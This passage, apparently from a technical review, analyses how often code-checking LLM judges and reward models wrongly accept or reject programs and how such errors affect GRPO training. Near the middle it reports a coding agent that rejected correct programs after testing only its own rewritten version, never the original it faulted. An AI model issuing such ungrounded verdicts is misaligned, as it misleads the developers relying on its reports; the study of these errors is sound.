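Here $n_b$ is the number of programs in bin $b$. With two bins divided at 0.5, Model A has four programs in the upper bin, with an average score of 0.75, and three of them are correct. The lower bin has a gap of 0.05 and contains six of the ten programs, so the ECE is 0.03. Model B's upper bin has an average score of 0.76, but only three of its eight programs are correct, and its ECE is 0.35.

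| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 100% | 100% |
| FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | 17% | 83% |
| FNR at a threshold of 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| J | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 58% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.03 | 0.35 |

### Why best-of-N can miss a high FPR

Model B has a perfect best-of-5 result but a negative J. Training uses all five scores, while best-of-5 depends only on which program scores highest, so the other four could have any lower scores without changing the result.

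If the reward on task 1 is 1 for scores of at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, model B accepts four programs, three of them wrong, and rejects the correct one that scored 0.4. In GRPO, each accepted program gets an advantage of +0.5 and the rejected one gets −2.0. The update therefore makes three wrong programs more likely, and the only program it makes less likely is correct. Using the raw scores as rewards doesn't solve the problem, because the wrong program that scored 0.8 gets an advantage of +0.60 and the correct one that scored 0.4 gets −1.79.

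Shum and colleagues found a similar mismatch with two real reward models. Best-of-N selection using them raised a coding agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But their AUCs differed by 0.095, one had three times the calibration error of the other, and only the better-calibrated one supported stable training.

Best-of-N results at one value of N can also be a poor guide to results at another. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given task and N, best-of-N accuracy depends only on the share of the policy's programs that are correct and on the ROC curve. As N grows, the highest score moves toward the top of the range, so accuracy comes to depend only on the curve's strictest thresholds.

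Two more invented models, C and D, illustrate this. Model C scores 60% of correct programs above every wrong one and gives the other 40% the same distribution of scores as the wrong programs. Model D scores 60% of wrong programs below every correct one and gives the other 40% the same distribution of scores as the correct programs. Suppose 20% of the policy's programs are correct.

| | Model C | Model D |
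|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-2 accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Best-of-N accuracy as N becomes very large | 100% | 38% |
| FPR at the threshold where FNR is 10% | 75% | 36% |

With enough samples, the policy will write at least one correct program that Model C scores above every wrong one, so selecting the top-scoring program eventually always succeeds. Model D's top-scoring programs include both correct and wrong ones, however many the policy writes. But Model D is a much better checker if training needs to accept 90% of correct programs. AUC can't distinguish the two models because it averages over every threshold, including those too strict or too lenient for anyone to use.

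Best-of-N also depends heavily on the policy, because the reward model's choice matters only when the N programs include both correct and incorrect ones. The result therefore means little without the accuracy of a random choice and the share of tasks with at least one correct program to compare it with.

### High scores with no information inside a group

Suppose a test set contains ten programs for each of two tasks. Nine are correct for the easy task and one for the hard task. A reward model scores every program for the easy task 0.9 and every program for the hard task 0.1. Its AUC is 0.90 and its calibration error is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, the FPR and FNR are both 10%, so J is 0.8.

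This model has learned only to tell hard tasks from easy ones. All the scores within each task are equal, so every GRPO advantage is zero. Pairwise accuracy reveals the problem because every pair within a task is a tie, which gives 50% if ties count as half. Calculating J separately for each task also reveals it, because the model accepts everything on the easy task and rejects everything on the hard one, so J is zero on both.

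Shum and colleagues argue for calibration by deriving that a perfectly calibrated reward gives, on average, the same policy update as the true label. The model in the example above is perfectly calibrated but produces no update on either task, whereas the true labels would produce one on both. The derivation also needs to assume that, among programs with the same score, the correct ones push the policy in the same direction, on average, as the wrong ones.

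Conversely, poor calibration can be harmless. Halving all of Model A's scores would raise its ECE from 0.03 to 0.185 but leave every GRPO advantage unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Calibration matters more when the training method uses the raw score directly, or when developers rely on a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

ECE also needs a large sample. With ten bins instead of two, Model A's ECE rises from 0.03 to 0.31, because most bins then hold a single program and their accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. Shum and colleagues also used ten bins, but they had 16,000 agent records.

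Pairwise accuracy is the closest of these metrics to what GRPO uses when it trains on raw scores, but it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. It also can't include tasks on which every program is correct or every program is wrong. When every program is wrong, the only errors a checker can make are false positives.

### What to report

For a reward model intended for training, FPR and FNR should come first, with the other metrics as supplements. A useful report would follow these steps:

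1. State the threshold and how it was chosen. If training will use raw scores, count a program as accepted when it scores above its group's average. By that rule, Model A accepts one of the six wrong programs and Model B accepts three.
2. Give both error rates with the counts behind them, the number of tasks and an interval from resampling whole tasks. For example: "accepted 106 of 200 wrong programs from 25 tasks, FPR 53%, 95% interval 38% to 68%".
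3. Report both rates separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, grouped by how often the policy succeeds. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49% in the hardest.
4. Name the model that wrote the programs and its stage of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring on the policy's own output at both the start and the end of training.

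## What error rates have been found

Published error rates for checkers that read code without running it vary widely. One reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current language models as judges, and they accepted about 1%. False-negative rates range from under 4% to over 60%. Checker quality explains part of this range, but the programs, labels, prompts and thresholds also differ between measurements.

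The table lists the main results. "Verdict only" means the judge answers yes or no. "Explain and fix" means it must also justify a rejection and supply corrected code. A rate given for several judges is their average.

| Source | Checker | Programs | True labels from | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026 | RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model | APPS solutions, half with inserted bugs | Presence of an inserted bug | 53% | 23.3% |
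| Hu and Chong, 2026 | SWE-Critix, a trained judge | Records of coding agents | Unit tests | 35.9% | 14.8% |
| *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, 2025 | GPT-4-turbo | Java functions, mostly by language models | Unit tests | 50% | 28% |
| Same | GPT-4-turbo | Python functions, mostly by language models | Unit tests | 35% | 54% |
| *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, 2026 | Five judges, verdict only | Python reference solutions and buggy versions | Benchmark | 11.5% | 41.9% |
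| Same | Five judges, explain and fix | Same | Benchmark | 7.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, November 2026 | Six judges, verdict only | Same | Benchmark | 6.8% | 14.9% |
| Same | Six judges, explain and fix | Same | Benchmark | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Same | Six judges, verdict only | Audited subset, plus Java | Stronger tests | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| Same | Six judges, explain and fix | Audited subset, plus Java | Stronger tests | 0.8% | 16.0% |
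| Same | Six judges, verdict only | Audited subset, plus Java | Tests and case-by-case checks | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Same | Six judges, explain and fix | Audited subset, plus Java | Tests and case-by-case checks | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Mahmud, 2026 | Twelve judges | Verilog, failed attempts by a language model | Simulation | 5.6% | 22% |
| Same | Twelve judges | Verilog, mutants | Simulation | 1.8% | 21% |

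### Reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues measured RM-Mistral-7B's error rates on a fifth of their APPS data, after inserting bugs into half of the correct solutions. They found a false positive rate of 53%, but the true rate is somewhat lower if any of the inserted changes left a program working.

The same procedure gave very different results for two reward models for school mathematics. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The other model, trained by the RLHFlow project, had an FPR of 21.6% and an FNR of 32.4%. Zero is an arbitrary threshold for a pairwise model, so a model may look lenient or strict at zero only because of where its scores happen to lie. A stricter threshold would lower RM-Mistral-7B's FPR but make it reject more correct programs, and the two published rates aren't enough to work out how many more.

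SWE-Critix is also more likely to accept wrong work than to reject correct work, although it gives a verdict directly and needs no threshold. Its J of 0.49 is twice that of RM-Mistral-7B, but the two numbers are hard to compare because they come from very different tasks.

Developers of code reward models often report how well a model ranks programs, which leaves both error rates unknown. Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler beats earlier reward models by 3.3 points on the code part of RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models. They also had Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, choose the best of eight programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Its choices scored 37.7, against 43.6 for a method that generates and runs tests. Skywork's model evidently makes more ranking mistakes than the tests do, but it could be giving wrong programs high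 scores, correct programs low scores, or both.

### Judges that reject correct code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that LLM judges produced more false negatives than false positives. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models each judged 737 pairs of Python programs, one correct and one buggy. The programs came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a collection of 40 short algorithms with known bugs. When they gave only a verdict, the judges rejected 41.9% of the correct programs on average and accepted 11.5% of the buggy ones.

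The error rates behind the averages vary widely across models and benchmarks. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs and accepted 2.4% of the buggy ones. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 74.7% of the correct MBPP programs. Mistral Small 3.1 accepted 40% of the buggy programs in QuixBugs and rejected 40% of the correct ones.

Asking for more than a verdict usually made the judges stricter. On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 74.1% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 87.9% when it had to supply a fix as well. Asking for an explanation lowered its FPR from 3.7% to zero, but J fell from 0.60 to 0.26. The prompts ask for the verdict first, so the request alone changed GPT-4o's verdicts, before it had written any analysis.

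The effect isn't universal. When Mistral Small had to explain its verdicts on HumanEval, its FPR rose from 6.7% to 14.6% and its FNR fell from 35.9% to 31.1%. A low FPR can simply mean that a judge rejects nearly everything. With explanations, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 0.4% of the buggy MBPP programs, but also only 8.1% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.08.

The paper sorts 4,190 explanations for mistaken rejections by the fault the judge claimed to have found. In 48% of them, the judge said the logic was wrong or incomplete, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% alleged an error at a boundary, such as `<` where the code needed `<=`, and 12% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Many of the alleged faults could be checked by running the program on one example.

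Some verdicts didn't match their explanations. GPT-4o, used as an evaluator, flagged 61 contradictions in its own earlier answers. In 93% of these, it had rejected code that its explanation described as correct. In 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, it accepted the code but described a defect.

### The same programs with better labels

These rates depend on the benchmark's labels, and many of the labels were wrong. Farrag audited the programs and found that the MBPP test code defined its checks but never called them, so every MBPP program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so a mistake on one reference solution could count several times. Eight faulty reference solutions appeared a total of 46 times.

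Of 528 distinct buggy MBPP programs, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation. The prompt told judges to ignore indentation, and 28 of these programs were apparently correct apart from it. If a judge followed the instructions and accepted those 28, they would have been counted as false positives.

Farrag then gave the same prompts to six newer models from six companies, most of them small and inexpensive. When giving only a verdict, they rejected 14.9% of the programs originally labelled correct, compared with 41.9% for the original five judges. The newer models are probably better at the task, but the sampling settings, system prompt and means of access also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

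The audit removed programs that didn't compile or whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, and it added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. On the remaining 1,036 programs, the FNR was 10.6% (95% interval 8.3% to 12.9%) and the FPR was 1.0%. Farrag then searched for valid inputs that made the "correct" programs rejected by judges fail. This search and earlier checks found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. Of 39 found late in the search, a judge had already identified the defect in 29. After Farrag removed the 79 defective programs and restored some that had been wrongly excluded, the FNR fell to 3.7%.

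That last rate may be slightly too low because Farrag searched for defects mainly among rejected programs. Defective programs that the judges accepted are therefore more likely to have stayed in the correct group, where they count as correct acceptances. The result also depends on whether a program counts as wrong if it fails only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for its type. Counting 29 such programs as correct raises the FNR to 5.0%.

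The benchmark's labels made the newer judges look much stricter than they were. The labels probably did the same to the original five judges, but measuring by how much would require rescoring those judges' answers.

Asking for an explanation and a fix still raised the FNR on the audited programs, by 5.4 points (interval 4.0 to 6.7). On the corrected labels, the increase was 2.2 points. Judges rejected 1.4 to 1.5 times as many correct programs with this prompt, about the same relative change as in the original experiment, but the starting rate was much lower.

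Current models also differ widely. With the verdict-only prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the audited correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Larger models seem to do better. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Farrag cites similar evidence from CodeJudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark. On it, models that reason before answering judged code better than models that don't.

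Asking the same judge again usually did not correct a mistaken rejection. Farrag had second answers for 167 rejections of audited correct programs. Of these, 28 changed to acceptances and 139 (83%) did not.

### Judges that accept wrong code

Prompted judges can also accept too much wrong code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, eight language models wrote functions for CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python tasks with unit tests. The same models then judged one another's functions and the human reference solutions. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions. In Python it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. It leaned toward acceptance in Java and rejection in Python, and it did not separate correct from wrong functions well in either language, with a J of 0.22 for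 Java and 0.11 for Python.

The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 79% of the wrong Java functions and 82% of the correct ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information about whether the code was correct. All eight models are now old, and their rates are a poor guide to how a current judge would rate the same functions.

The paper manually analysed 15 false positives from each judge. In 37% of them, the judge missed wrong behaviour. In 32%, the function depended on another part of the project, and the judge's input didn't show this. In 27%, the task description was ambiguous. A better model may not fix the last two groups, because the judge lacks the information it needs.

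Missing context doesn't explain the poor results as a whole, though. When the researchers kept only the 80 Java and 58 Python tasks whose functions used nothing outside the standard library, they reached the same conclusions about the judges' accuracy.

The leading cause of false negatives, by contrast, was that the judge misdescribed the code. In a third of those examined, it rejected a function for statements that weren't in the code or for omitting a requirement that the function implemented. A developer can catch this error by comparing the judge's explanation with the code, but a training run that uses only the verdict has no such check.

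### Why some checkers look strict and others lenient

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that judges reject too much and reward models accept too much. GPT-4-turbo, a prompted judge, accepted half of the wrong Java functions, while AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, accepted almost no wrong answers.

RM-Mistral-7B mostly erred by accepting buggy code, while the five judges in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* mostly erred by rejecting correct code. Clean reference solutions can't explain this difference, because both experiments used reference solutions as the correct programs and buggy variants of them as the wrong ones. The models themselves, the zero threshold and the wording of the prompts are more likely causes. Label errors also made the judges seem stricter than they were.

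The same checker's false positive rate (FPR) can vary with the type of bug. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports a test in which a bug was inserted into each of 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had accepted. GPT-4-turbo's FPR was 3% on the Python functions with inserted bugs and 35% on the wrong Python functions in the main experiment, most of which language models had written while trying to produce correct code.

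Part of that gap comes from selection. Both judges had already been right about all 332 functions, so these were probably easier to judge than the rest. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 36% of the harmless Python rewrites, so it didn't reject the mutants purely because it recognised the bugs. But in Mahmud's hardware experiment, which used the same tasks for both kinds of wrong design, the judges still accepted failed attempts three times as often as mutants.

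This limits what we can conclude from the newest judges' 1% FPR. Farrag's wrong programs are short functions with known bugs, not failed attempts by a policy. A developer who uses one of these judges as a reward should expect a higher FPR, but none of these experiments shows how much higher.

### Stronger authors, harder mistakes

A checker's FPR can also rise because the model writing the code gets better. The checker cited by Gupta and Joshi missed a far larger share of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's. More of a stronger model's failures are plausible from beginning to end.

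The CoderEval experiment offers some indirect evidence for code. For each author, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports a bias $b$, the share of functions that the judge accepted minus the share that passed the tests. If $p$ is the share that passed, then

$$b = \text{FPR}\,(1-p) - \text{FNR}\,p$$

GPT-4-turbo's bias $b$ on Java was 0.19 for functions written by DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, 0.35 for those by GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.41 for its own. Stronger models should have a higher $p$, which would lower $b$ if the error rates were fixed, because there would be fewer wrong functions to accept and more correct ones to reject. Since $b$ rose instead, GPT-4-turbo must have accepted a larger share of the stronger models' wrong functions, rejected a smaller share of their correct ones, or both.

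Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the small model's functions and 40% of GPT-4-turbo's passed, and that GPT-4-turbo, as the judge, had an FNR of 20% on both. Its FPR would then have been 29% on the small model's functions and 82% on its own. A preference for its own style may have raised GPT-4-turbo's bias on its own code, but the bias was also high on GPT-3.5-turbo's code. For some other judges, including DeepSeek Coder 33B, the bias was about the same on code from weak and strong models. If the strong models' code passed more tests, the error rates of these judges must also have differed between weak and strong models.

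The same calculation weakens the paper's finding that judges underrate human code. The researchers excluded every human solution that failed its tests, so $p$ was 1 and the bias could only be zero or negative. GPT-4-turbo's bias of −0.47 on human-written Java means it rejected 47% of those solutions. That is well above its overall FNR of 28%, so it rejected correct human code more often than correct model-written code. But the human solutions covered every task, including ones the models couldn't solve, and the difficulty of those tasks may explain the gap more than human style does.

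If stronger models do make mistakes that are harder to spot, a fixed checker's error rates can rise during training even if the policy never learns to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

### What judges gain from seeing the program run

Seeing a program's execution results might keep a judge from missing bugs or reporting ones that don't exist. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BigCodeReward, a benchmark built from about 4,700 votes. Users had given a request to two anonymous language models, watched both programs run and voted for the better one. Fifteen models then had to predict whether each vote was a win for the first program, a win for the second or a tie. They did this first from the code alone and then from the code and its output, which could include text, plots or screenshots.

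Thirteen of the fifteen models agreed with the users' votes more often when they were given the output. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from 58.7% to 66.2%, the highest of any model with the output. The gains were often largest for visual work. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 16.8 points on diagrams but by only 5.9 on problem solving, which is mainly algorithmic. Even with the output, every model disagreed with the users on at least a third of the votes.

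The two exceptions were versions of InternVL3. The larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. It did worse on websites, games and diagrams but better on problem solving, which suggests it had trouble interpreting images.

BigCodeReward measures models' agreement with people's preferences. A person's vote may depend on how a website looks as much as on whether it works, so the results can't be converted into a false positive or false negative rate. The fifteen models it tested were all prompted judges, despite the reference to reward models in the benchmark's name.

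Farrag instead tested whether execution results help judges assess correctness. Showing judges the examples in the task description with the program's output for each lowered the FNR by 1.5 points (interval 0.4 to 2.7) and the FPR by 0.5 points on the audited labels. On the corrected labels, the FNR fell by only 0.4 points, and the interval included zero. The difference from BigCodeReward isn't surprising, since a judge can often work out what a short function returns for a printed example but can hardly work out what a website looks like.

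In a smaller test, Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run code while reviewing HumanEval programs. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18.2%. It issued commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, so it never tested whether the original had the fault it had reported.

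## What random errors do to training

A policy could learn even from RM-Mistral-7B, which has an FPR of 53% and an FNR of 23.3%, if the reward model's errors were random. Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the program is correct. The reward model then accepts every wrong program with the same probability, whether the bug is an off-by-one loop or a missing null check, and rejects every correct program with the same probability.

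No reward model's errors are entirely random, since its score depends on the program's text. But random errors are the simplest case to analyze, and they give a baseline for errors that depend on the program, which can do far more damage.

### How much of the signal is left

A wrong program earns a reward of 1 with probability FPR. A correct one earns it with probability 1 − FNR, which is the same as FPR + J. With $r^*$ for the true label and $\tilde r$ for the checker's verdict, one formula covers both cases:

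$$E[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

Every program receives the constant FPR on average, so it can't favor one program over another, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the average reward is FPR + $Jp$, and the subtraction leaves

$$J\,(r^* - p)$$

With a perfect checker, the signal would be $r^* - p$. Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by J, and its direction stays correct as long as J is positive. El Mansouri and colleagues prove the matching result for the gradient of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

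Ordinary GRPO does divide by it, and the errors change the standard deviation too. In a large group it is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with true labels and $\tilde\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ with the checker's verdicts, where $q = \text{FPR} + Jp$ is the share of programs that the checker accepts. The share of the signal that is left is then

$$J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

For example, in a group of eight programs, a checker might accept one of the two correct programs and three of the six wrong ones. Four programs earn 1 and four earn 0, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages of the two correct programs cancel, as do those of the six wrong programs, three of which get +1 and three −1. Both error rates are 50%, and as expected when J is 0, the step makes neither correct nor wrong programs more likely as a class. The probabilities of individual programs do change, but if the errors are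 random, the checker will accept different programs next time and the changes will average out.

If the checker instead accepts both correct programs and the same three wrong ones, J is 0.5. The five accepted programs each have an advantage of +0.77, and the three rejected ones each have −1.29. The total is +1.55 for the correct programs and −1.55 for the wrong ones. With a perfect checker, the correct programs would have a total of +3.46, so 45% of the signal is left, which matches the formula.

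### Why false positives cost more on hard tasks

The same two error rates can produce mostly good rewards on one task and mostly bad ones on another. The share of rewarded programs that are correct, called the precision of the reward, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The table applies this formula to RM-Mistral-7B's error rates. The last column is $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, the share of a perfect checker's signal that is left.

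| Policy is right | Rewarded programs that are correct | Rejected programs that are correct | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 13.9% | 5.2% | 14% |
| 30% | 38.3% | 17.5% | 22% |
| 60% | 68.5% | 42.6% | 25% |
| 90% | 92.9% | 81.7% | 16% |

On the hardest tasks in the table, 86% of the programs that GRPO makes more likely are wrong. The policy can still improve, because the programs that GRPO makes less likely are wrong even more often. But the difference is small, so it takes many samples for the average effect to become visible.

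False positives cause most of the trouble on hard tasks. When 10% of programs are correct, RM-Mistral-7B's precision would rise only from 13.9% to 17.3% if it never rejected a correct program. Halving its false positive rate instead would raise precision to 24.3%.

Two checkers with the same J can leave different amounts of signal, because false positives and false negatives affect the standard deviation differently. Suppose two checkers both have a J of 0.3. The strict one rejects every wrong program but also 70% of the correct ones, and the lenient one accepts every correct program but also 70% of the wrong ones. On a task that the policy solves 10% of the time, the strict checker leaves 53% of the signal and the lenient one 20%. The strict checker accepts very few programs, so each accepted program gets a large advantage, and all of them are correct. At a success rate of 50% the two checkers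 are equally good, and on easier tasks the lenient one is better.

### Does noise change the speed or the endpoint?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how the policy's success rate on a task changes during training. They write it for the probability of a wrong program. For the probability $p$ of a correct one, it is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

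Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $J/\tilde\sigma$ is the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong programs. One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because a training step needs both correct and wrong programs to compare. The other appears because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the network's raw output changes.

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

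- If J is above 0, the success rate rises toward 100%.
- If J is 0, it drifts without any trend.
- If J is below 0, it falls toward zero.

A policy that never solves a task stays at zero in every case, since GRPO has no correct program to make more likely.

In the first case, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The slowdown can exceed 1/J because $\tilde\sigma$ also changes. With RM-Mistral-7B's error rates, 1/J is 4.2, but learning on a task with a 10% success rate would be about seven times slower than with true labels.

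Late in training, false negatives matter more. If the FNR is zero, the share of wrong programs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any FNR above zero, it falls only as 1/t. Cutting that share from 1% to 0.1% then multiplies total training time by 10, compared with about 3.2 when the FNR is zero. So even in this theory, noise can do more than slow training by a fixed factor.

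Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python tasks. They ran unit tests on the model's programs, then flipped some of the results at random to produce chosen error rates. They trained the model five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps per run, with eight programs per group. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation tasks on the first attempt.

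| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. The size of the collapse is harder to explain, since a J of −0.1 did far more harm than a J of 0.3 did good. One possible cause is that failing policies tend to write longer answers, and the training software gave zero reward to answers over the length limit. This may have pushed the real J below −0.1.

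The experiment can't confirm that the endpoint stays the same, because the noisy runs were still well behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have finished.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 correspond to the strict and lenient checkers above, and the policy trained with false positives did worse. The standard deviation explains this better than the 1/t² and 1/t results, which Rad and colleagues connect to it. Those results favor the run with no false negatives, which did worse, and they describe a policy that is nearly always right, while these policies were right less than a fifth of the time. At a success rate of 12.8%, the equation predicts that the strict checker's signal is about 2.3 times as strong as the lenient checker's, but it assumes very large groups. In groups of eight, the strict checker rejects everything about 73% of the time, and the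 policy learns nothing from those groups. Allowing for this reduces the strict checker's advantage to about 25%.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a similar result with less noise. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores over six benchmarks. GRPO reached 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives, each averaged over three runs. J is 0.9 in both noisy settings. By the formula, the two errors are equally harmful on tasks that the policy solves half the time, so difficulty explains the gap between them only if the policy solved most of the training tasks less than half the time.

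### A lower endpoint under a penalty

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors make the policy settle at a strictly lower success rate, however long training continues. This appears to be the opposite of what Rad and colleagues concluded.

Their proof assumes a KL penalty, which is the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, here the policy before training. Let $\beta$ be its strength and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's success rate on the task. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the success rate after round $k$ satisfies

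$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma(p_{k-1})}$$

The last term is the gain from the reward. Errors always make it smaller, so the success rate settles at a lower value, though still above $p_{\text{ref}}$ if J is positive.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the penalty. These are the values that the recursion reaches when it starts from a reference model with a 10% success rate:

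| Penalty strength β | Perfect checker | RM-Mistral-7B's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 15% |
| 0.2 | over 99% | 58% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 97% |

The two results are compatible because Rad and colleagues state their claim for training without a KL penalty, where even a weak push from the reward in the right direction is eventually enough, since nothing opposes it. With a penalty, the policy settles where the reward's push balances the penalty's pull toward the reference model. Noise weakens only the push, so the policy settles closer to the reference model. Rad and colleagues derive the same kind of balance point when they add a KL penalty to their own equation, and it approaches a perfect success rate as the penalty shrinks to zero.

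The difference may matter less to a developer than it seems, because training runs end after a fixed budget, and a policy that learns more slowly will usually have a lower score at that point, with or without a penalty.

### How much noise training has tolerated

El Mansouri and colleagues measured the loss by flipping correct labels at random while training small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives the accuracy of their Dr. GRPO runs before any correction for the noise.

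| FPR | FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Accuracy falls with J in both columns, but the size of the drop does not depend on J alone. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points at a J of 0.3, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. Part of the loss may also come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs did not cap the size of each update, and that restoring the cap in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

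Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses on code. They trained Qwen3 8B without a KL penalty on 374 MBPP tasks with three unit tests each, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. They selected groups of sixteen programs at random, with a chosen probability, and inverted every test result in those groups. This makes the FPR and FNR equal, so inverting 20% of groups gives a J of 0.6. The scores below are the average share of tests passed on 90 validation tasks, taken from two evaluations late in training.

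| Groups flipped | J | Score | Difference from clean, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 89.0% | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 88.4% | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 88.4% | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 87.0% | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 80.6% | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

At noise levels up to 20%, the measured loss was under a point, though the intervals include losses of up to about 4 points; at 40%, the loss was clear. At 50%, where J is 0, the runs varied widely and averaged 35.5%, below the untrained model's 48.7%. Their best scores earlier in training had averaged 59.9%. Some of that early gain was probably unrelated to correctness, because answers without a code block still received a fixed penalty that the noise did not affect.

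Inverting a whole group is an unusually mild form of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group exactly, so inverting 20% of groups reduces the average signal to 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 60%, of the clean one and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. A reward model is more likely to misjudge some programs in a group and not others, so we can't conclude that it can be wrong 20% of the time with little harm to training.

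Plesner and colleagues also inverted the results of individual programs, each with a probability of 10%. Qwen3 8B's best score was then 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when whole groups were inverted together and 90.0% without noise. GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, reached 86.6%, 90.0% and 90.5% in the same three conditions. Most of the settings with individually inverted results had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

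There is good reason to expect a difference in this direction. Suppose that all sixteen programs in a group are correct. Inverting every reward in the group leaves the rewards equal, so every advantage is zero and the error does no harm. If the checker instead has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each program, there is an 81% chance that it rejects at least one. When it rejects exactly one, that correct program gets an advantage of −3.87. Groups in which every program is correct become more common as the policy improves, so a growing part of each update is noise.

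The study also varied the two error rates separately, over 25 combinations, but these runs can't show which kind of error is worse. One random draw decided whether all the passes in a group became failures, and another decided whether all the failures became passes. If only one of these changes happened, every program in the group got the same reward and the group had no effect on training. If both happened, every advantage was reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the chance of any of these outcomes.

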